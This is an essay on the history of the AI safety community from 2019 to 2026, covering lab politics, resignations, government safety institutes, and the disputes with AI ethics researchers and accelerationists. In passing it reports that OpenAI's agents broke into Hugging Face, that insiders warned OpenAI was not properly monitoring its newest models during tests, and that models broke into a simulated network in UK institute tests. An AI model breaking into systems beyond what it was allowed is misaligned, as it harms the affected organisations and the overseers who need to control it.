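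OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Amodei, its vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five other former employees founded Anthropic. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees say the group left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some also mention personal conflict between Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community.

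Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but delayed its release, saying this was partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic's founders would give up a commercial lead, and that one company's restraint achieves little if a competitor does not share it. Other companies have adopted Anthropic's policies more readily than its restraint. In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to train or release more dangerous models until it had matching safeguards. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents within eight months.

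### Two public statements in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not pause. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and more than 30,000 others signed it. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short, while AI ethics researchers objected that the letter focused on imaginary dangers. No leading lab paused, and Musk founded a new AI company, xAI, the same month the letter was published.

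In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that called reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited scientists in the field. The statement was easy to sign because it did not commit them to any action.

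The CAIS statement probably had more effect on politicians. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. In November the British government held an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The statement's contribution to the summit is hard to judge, because Britain had announced a taskforce on these models in April, before CAIS published the statement.

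### The OpenAI board crisis, November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a legal duty to the organisation's mission rather than to investors, and it could dismiss the chief executive. Four of its six members voted to do so: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had worked at Open Philanthropy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology executive who had been a trustee of the effective altruist charity Effective Ventures.

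On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Altman and removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman. Brockman resigned that evening. On Saturday investors pressed for Altman's return, and a senior executive told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or safety practices. Negotiations failed on Sunday, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return and that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board.

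The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. In a 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given it inaccurate information about safety processes. In sworn testimony in October 2025, Sutskever said he had sent the other three a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Much of its evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down, that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, and that Altman's conduct had not required it.

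Many press accounts at the time described an effective altruist coup to slow AI down. They pointed to Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism, and to a paper in which Toner had compared Anthropic's restraint favourably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Sutskever testified that over the weekend the board had also discussed a merger that would put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. But Sutskever, who wrote the case against Altman, opposed the merger, and neither he nor D'Angelo came from effective altruism. The evidence fits a dispute about honesty much better than a plan to stop AI, though some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety.

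The result may matter more than the cause for the strategy of relying on insiders. Toner and McCauley had about as much formal power as safety advocates have ever had over an AI company, and they lost within five days. Employees expected to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Microsoft could have hired the whole workforce.

### Superalignment and the departures that followed

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out within four years how to control systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but the promise did not cover chips it bought later.

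The team seems never to have received even that computing power. Former staff told the journalist Jeremy Kahn in May 2024 that executives had repeatedly refused its requests for more. Sutskever and Leike resigned that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic. Fortune (2024) observed that Anthropic had been the main beneficiary of such moves, and that other leaders had left OpenAI for it before Leike. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* claims that safety staff have won significant computing power for alignment research, but this is hard to accept when the best-known promise of it seems not to have been kept.

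In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for leaking information. He said that the document he had shared with outside researchers for comment was harmless, and that he was dismissed partly because of a memo he had sent the board about poor security. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned that spring and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper then exposed OpenAI's use of such agreements. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, left for Anthropic in August. In October Miles Brundage resigned and OpenAI broke up his team, which had advised on readiness for very capable AI. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

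In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Their appeal to the government suggests that they did not expect to slow their employers down from within.

That October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Balesni said OpenAI had dismissed them for putting safety before its short-term interests. Korbak said managers had cited how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*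 that the company had reportedly checked their phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. OpenAI has not said publicly what they shared, so outsiders cannot tell whose account is right.

Citing The New York Times, twenty House Democrats wrote in a letter about the dismissals that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. According to the letter, OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models by late October. The public incident, rather than the employees' warnings, appears to have prompted the pause.

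### Fellows in Washington

People in the community also took jobs in government, or paid for others to take them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Remco Zwetsloot founded in 2022 with Open Philanthropy's support, places people with technical knowledge in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Horizon selects fellows and trains them in how policy works. Host offices then interview the fellows and choose whom to take, for placements of up to two years. Horizon usually pays the fellow, so the host gets a specialist at little or no cost.

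In October 2023 Politico described Horizon as part of a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers that, in the headline's words, "took over" Washington.

Politico reported that Horizon fellows worked on AI at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and on congressional committees. Critics told Politico that the network of fellows drew attention away from AI's present harms, and that the licensing rules it favoured would help leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to which Open Philanthropy had ties. Horizon replied that it does not direct its fellows' work, and Open Philanthropy said it had no part in choosing or placing them.

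Politico established who paid whom, but it did not identify a bill that a fellow had changed to suit a donor. The replies do not resolve the concern, because a funder can influence policy without giving instructions, by paying for staff who already share its interests. Two months later, Politico reported that Microsoft, Google and other technology companies had also helped pay for AI fellows in Congress, through a science association.

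### The British and American institutes

In Britain, safety advocates helped build a new government body. In June 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay against racing towards "God-like AI", became chair of the government's new £100 million taskforce, soon named the Frontier AI Taskforce. Bengio and Christiano advised it, and it hired or worked with people from several of the community's organisations. In November the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, led its research. Jade Leung, who had co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI and worked at OpenAI, became its chief technology officer.

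The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024, after the news site VentureBeat had reported that some NIST staff objected to his links with effective altruism. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The companies took part voluntarily, and neither institute could stop a release.

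The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025. In February Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and ministers said it would concentrate on crime, cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech. The safety community lost little by this, since catastrophic misuse had always been one of its main concerns. The American institute changed more. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January, the institute's director left in February, and in June it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with instructions to help American companies and resist burdensome foreign rules. It kept testing models, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

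The British institute is still one of the main public testers of new models. In December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. Its findings inform ministers and companies but are not binding.

### The break with Anthropic in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026. He wrote in a post that both companies were "gambling with our lives". The post reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). A public campaign followed. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). His colleagues could see the danger but carried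 on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and writing that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". A year earlier, Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone whose work at Anthropic seemed worthwhile. Hubinger's research can be useful even if Anthropic is not on course to solve the problem, but his admission weakens the case for the company as a whole, which depends on it making safety progress fast enough to justify its part in the race. Within days, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*).

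On 18 November, the day before Anthropic listed its shares, CAIS published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), CAIS accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while presenting it to investors as an advantage. CAIS also accuses the company of removing its commitment to pause unilaterally from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

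The signatories include Nate Soares, the president of MIRI; Max Tegmark of FLI; and Irving, formerly of the British institute. They also include Guillaume Verdon, a leading accelerationist, and Émile Torres, one of the community's harshest critics, so the signatories do not necessarily agree on what should happen next. None of the roughly 90 people named on the website lists an affiliation with METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research or Coefficient Giving. The community's campaigners broke with Anthropic more clearly than its funders and evaluators did. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, sees closeness to the industry as a reason for others to take the lead.

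On the day of Anthropic's IPO, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Coxon was among the speakers. Police arrested at least four protesters who blocked the doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

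Anthropic's spokesperson answered that the company had tried to show that it could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Amodei had defended the company more fully in October, in his reply to Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate. He listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, including supporting a Californian safety law, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He defended the weaker scaling policy as necessary flexibility and admitted mistakes elsewhere. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions Amodei listed were expensive but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

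### What would show that insiders matter

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently let outside evaluators in. Anthropic's post *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four groups may publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

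These evaluators depend on the companies for access but not for promotion or shares, and their reports could show whether safety staff influence company decisions, which resignations and press releases cannot. The most useful evidence would be a dated record of what safety staff recommended, what commercial staff wanted and what executives decided. If executives repeatedly cancelled training runs or postponed releases on the advice of safety staff, at real cost to the company and before any public scandal, the case for relying on insiders would be much stronger. It would also help to know how often executives overruled such advice, since a company can easily publicise the one launch it delayed. Team sizes and published policies are much weaker evidence. The Superalignment team, for example, had famous leaders and a public promise of computing power but lasted less than a year.

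## How critics, journalists and politicians have described the community, 2018–2026

In October 2018, the American news site Vox opened Future Perfect, a section that became the AI safety community's most regular source of sympathetic coverage in a large news outlet. Its editors chose subjects much as effective altruists choose causes, so AI appeared alongside extreme poverty, factory farming and pandemics. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the launch, and other donors followed, including Sam Bankman-Fried's family foundation in 2022. Vox says it alone decides what to publish.

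### Kelsey Piper and the problem of closeness

Kelsey Piper, one of Future Perfect's first writers, had run the effective altruism group at Stanford as a student. In December 2018 she published a long explainer on why AI might threaten humanity, arranged as answers to questions a sceptical reader might ask. She later explained new models and profiled people working on the problem. In 2023 she started a blog about AI with Ajeya Cotra, who worked on the subject at Open Philanthropy.

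Piper's closeness to the people she covers might lead her to go easy on them, but she has mostly disclosed her ties and published anyway. In November 2022, days after FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried sent her messages in which he cursed regulators and agreed that his talk of ethics had been mostly a front. Piper confirmed that the messages were his and published them with a note about his foundation's grant to her section. Bankman-Fried complained that he had thought he was talking to a friend.

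In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and losing shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to the shares. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that contained the relevant clauses. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

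Neither story tested Piper's loyalty to the community much, because Bankman-Fried was already disgraced and several of the people OpenAI had silenced were safety researchers. An equally damaging investigation of Anthropic or Open Philanthropy would have been a harder test. In 2025 she moved to The Argument, a new magazine, where one of her first articles reported that cash payments in American trials had helped poor families less than supporters like her had hoped.

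### The feud with AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring software and the exploitation of workers who label data. Many of them see the AI safety community as a better-funded rival that takes these harms less seriously. Timnit Gebru, the best known of these critics, lost her job at Google in December 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Two years later she argued in Wired that effective altruist donors were steering AI research towards imaginary dangers while financing companies that caused real ones.

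The criticism that talk of extinction distracts from present harms spread quickly in 2023. *Nature* told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the Washington Post quoted critics who thought the community's claims sounded more like religion than research. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) calls both articles dismissive and responds mainly to the one in *Nature*. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, asked of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images, "is that not existential for her?" In *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), Victor Zhenyi Wang reads her question as a challenge to say whose safety the summit was about.

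Gebru and three co-authors had answered the Future of Life Institute's pause letter within days, partly because its first footnote cited their language-model paper. They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling AI-generated media, but objected that it treated AI as a force with a will of its own, when companies were choosing to take people's data, underpay workers and concentrate power. They wanted regulators to make those companies disclose how they build their systems and hold them accountable for the results.

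Gebru and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, made a broader attack in a 2024 paper. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism (an early form of transhumanism), singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism (which looks forward to humanity's spread through space), effective altruism and longtermism. They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that the same ideas drive both the race to build general AI and the fear of it. They also argued that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because engineers have to know what a product is for before they can check that it is safe.

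The paper's argument about testing is its strongest, and it does not depend on the history. The historical argument is weaker because an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true. Some of the personal and financial links are real, and Nick Bostrom's 1996 email shows why critics raise eugenics. But some people, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, came to fear advanced AI after careers in mainstream machine learning.

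In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) collected the complaints of both sides. Safety researchers reply that the acronym lumps together people who disagree, and that their critics often mock the idea of uncontrollable AI without refuting it. If such systems are coming, they say, working only on bias is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic. Ethics researchers complain that a group of mostly white, highly educated men claims to speak for humanity, and that companies have punished people for raising present harms. Bristow and colleagues think much of the quarrel stems from disagreement about how likely out-of-control AI is. They add that both sides distrust AI companies and support many of the same rules.

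In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose defining the field as all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias, privacy and misinformation. This definition would give ethics researchers a stronger claim to join official discussions of safety. It would not rank the harms, so funders would still have to decide which to work on first.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

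Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction charge in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

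Hoes was not trying to help the safety side. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, welcomes the result but objects that she called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes that public debate should not be "either-or".

The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline does not reduce a reader's other worries. But Gebru and other critics are mainly concerned about legislators, journalists and donors, who have to choose how to spend their time and money. Their record is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with discrimination, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and days later ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's effects on the public.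 But at Bletchley, three of the four round tables on risk were about subjects connected with catastrophe.

### How separate are the two fields?

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, only 9.5% used words from both lists. The rest split almost evenly between those that used only safety words and those that used only ethics words.

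Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same camp. Based on the paper's other figures, about half would have done so if researchers had chosen co-authors regardless of camp. The divide is real, but probably less clean than it looks. Just over half of these authors had used both vocabularies, but Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left them out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a camp, because the published percentages are exactly consistent with every counted author belonging to one camp or the other.

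Roytburg and Miller found that 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the camps run through the best-connected 5% of authors, although their abstract says that 5% of papers carry more than 85% of the links. When they shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. This is little evidence of a feud, because a few prolific people connect everyone else in most fields. A more telling result is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

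Keywords also show a paper's topic but not what its authors fear, so someone who makes image classifiers harder to fool may count as a safety researcher without ever having thought about extinction. Sampling only conference papers leaves out journals, books, company reports, preprints and forum posts, where much of the debate takes place.

### Investigations of the community's culture

Time magazine put William MacAskill on its cover in August 2022 with a warm profile of effective altruism. In February 2023 it published the accounts of seven women who described sexual harassment, coercion or assault by men in the movement. Owen Cotton-Barratt, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, then said he was the man in one account, which concerned sexual remarks to a woman he was hosting. He apologised and resigned from the board of Effective Ventures' British charity. Julia Wise, who handled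 complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had known about the incident since 2021 and apologised for mistakes in handling it.

Bloomberg Businessweek followed in March with a report on rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area. Women told the magazine that men in the AI safety scene had harassed or abused them, and that they could lose work if they complained because the same few people controlled jobs, housing and introductions. The report also described people whose dread of AI had contributed to mental breakdowns. The closest institutional link was to the Center for Applied Rationality, whose workshops many safety researchers attended. In 2018 the center had barred a man from its events after allegations of abuse and admitted mishandling earlier complaints about him.

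Leverage Research, which organised the first EA Summit in 2013, is the best-documented case of a coercive group. Zoe Curzi, a former member, wrote in 2021 that colleagues had practised intense psychological techniques on one another under managers who also held power over their careers, and that she took a long time to recover. Leverage's founder, Geoff Anders, apologised for the harm. Leverage was part of the community's early social world but did little AI safety research. In 2025 Ozy Brennan asked in Asterisk, a magazine with effective altruist funding, why rationalists had produced Leverage and so many similar groups. One reason Brennan gave was that people who believe they must save the world will tolerate a lot from anyone who promises to show them how.

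The Zizians were a small group around a blogger known as Ziz LaSota, who had attended the Center for Applied Rationality's programmes and then turned against it. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and three others at a masked protest outside one of its retreats. The authorities have since linked the group to six deaths in three states, including the January 2025 killings of a landlord in California and a Border Patrol agent in Vermont. Two of the dead were associates of the group. Newspapers often introduced the Zizians as an offshoot of the rationalists, which is historically accurate, but no AI safety organisation employed or funded them as a group. They regarded MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality as enemies, and other rationalists had published warnings about the Zizians before the 2025 killings.

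The misconduct reports are the most relevant to AI safety because they involve people who could help or harm a researcher's career. None of the journalists had comparable figures for another young field, so the reports do not show whether abuse is more common in this community. Even if it is not, a woman whose housemate, boss and grantmaker all know one another has good reason to keep quiet about it.

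### "Doomers" and accelerationists

People used "doomer" for pessimists about oil supplies and the climate long before they applied it to AI. The word caught on as a label for the AI safety community around 2023, helped by "effective accelerationism", a new movement that wanted to speed up AI development rather than pause it. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as Beff Jezos, had helped start the movement the year before, and its name was a joke at effective altruism's expense. Effective accelerationists hold that faster technological progress is good in itself and that attempts to control it will mostly give governments and large companies more power.

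Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests heavily in AI, brought these ideas to a larger audience. In a manifesto of October 2023, he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress and argued that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. A month later, many accelerationists blamed effective altruists for the attempt to remove Altman from OpenAI. In 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Anthropic became the main funder of an opposing group, Public First.

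### The campaign of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the largest wave of public alarm about AI so far, and the Trump administration responded within a week. According to Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, the president told Nvidia's chief executive, "The whole thing is a hoax." The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, an under secretary there, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump's adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that officials were using a series of memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

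A memo then circulated in the White House. Its author was a Trump political adviser who did not work there, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Dario Amodei as one of the builders of their network. The family ties in the memo are real. Amodei's sister Daniela is married to Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy. But Toby Ord and MacAskill founded the movement, not Amodei. Daniela Amodei has said she does not identify with the term "effective altruism", which is hard to reconcile with how many of Anthropic's early staff and funders came from effective altruist circles.

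Effective altruists are easy to portray as outsiders. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey of the movement in which 70% leaned left, 75% were white and the average age was 32. The left also attacks them. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes several competing factions rather than two sides.

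Effective altruists mostly answered critics by talking about charity. *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Jamil, 2026), a piece in Peter Singer's newsletter, cites $1.4 billion in donations directed through the charity evaluator GiveWell, which expects the money to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a fair reply to the charge that effective altruists do not care about living people, but it does not address whether they are right about AI.

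### Two accusations of a hidden campaign

Some conservative journalists argue that a network close to Anthropic manufactured the alarm. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) made this case in September. Justin Wang made it in more detail in a Stanford student paper, in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (2026). He looked at two nonprofits that had helped organise the July letter in which AI company employees asked for tools to pace development. A leader of one had worked at Longview Philanthropy and spoken at an effective altruist conference, and the other had funders from the community. Wang also noted that two congressmen who introduced AI bills in July, a Democrat and a Republican, had received donations linked to Anthropic.

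Most of these ties are real, and readers of such letters deserve to know about them. They show that the organisers share funders and acquaintances, but not that anyone planned the alarm. OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. The Center for AI Safety's public attack on Anthropic in November is also evidence against the idea that one network is working for the company.

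Tyler Johnston (2026) turned the accusation back on the critics in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, written for the newsletter Model Republic. He used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tying AI safety to the "woke left". All nine became much more common right after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future or other groups that oppose regulation. Others belonged to commentators with no known industry ties, including a few on the left who think companies use fear to advertise their products.

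Johnston's evidence of amplification is stronger than Wang's evidence of planning, because he counted what the accounts posted. But he searched for accounts that were attacking AI safety and did not run the same analysis on its supporters, who also posted heavily that month. A burst of similar posts also does not prove coordination, since everyone was reacting to the same news. Johnston is not neutral either, because he founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies.

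Both sides have a lot to gain. Anthropic could benefit from rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and some of the community's largest donors own its shares. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's leaders would profit from lighter regulation. According to Forlini, the administration fears that if development slows, the US will lose ground to China and the stock market will fall.

### What the public thinks

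Americans were uneasy about AI well before Coxon resigned. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. In a September 2026 Politico poll that Forlini cites, 63% said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research that suggests the issue gained more public attention in one week that month than in the whole previous year. The administration's attacks had not calmed people by then, but these polls can't show whether the attacks made people more worried, because Coxon's warning was in the news at the same time.

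People can believe in a risk without acting on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued ten months earlier that warnings of extinction had failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death, and that jobs, relationships and mental health worried them more. Coxon's post shows that such a warning can reach a huge audience when an insider gives up his job to make it. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) rejects the idea that AI will exterminate humanity, but thinks the fear may help the wider movement against large technology companies. If he is right, the talk of extinction that ethics researchers saw as a distraction could bring them new supporters.
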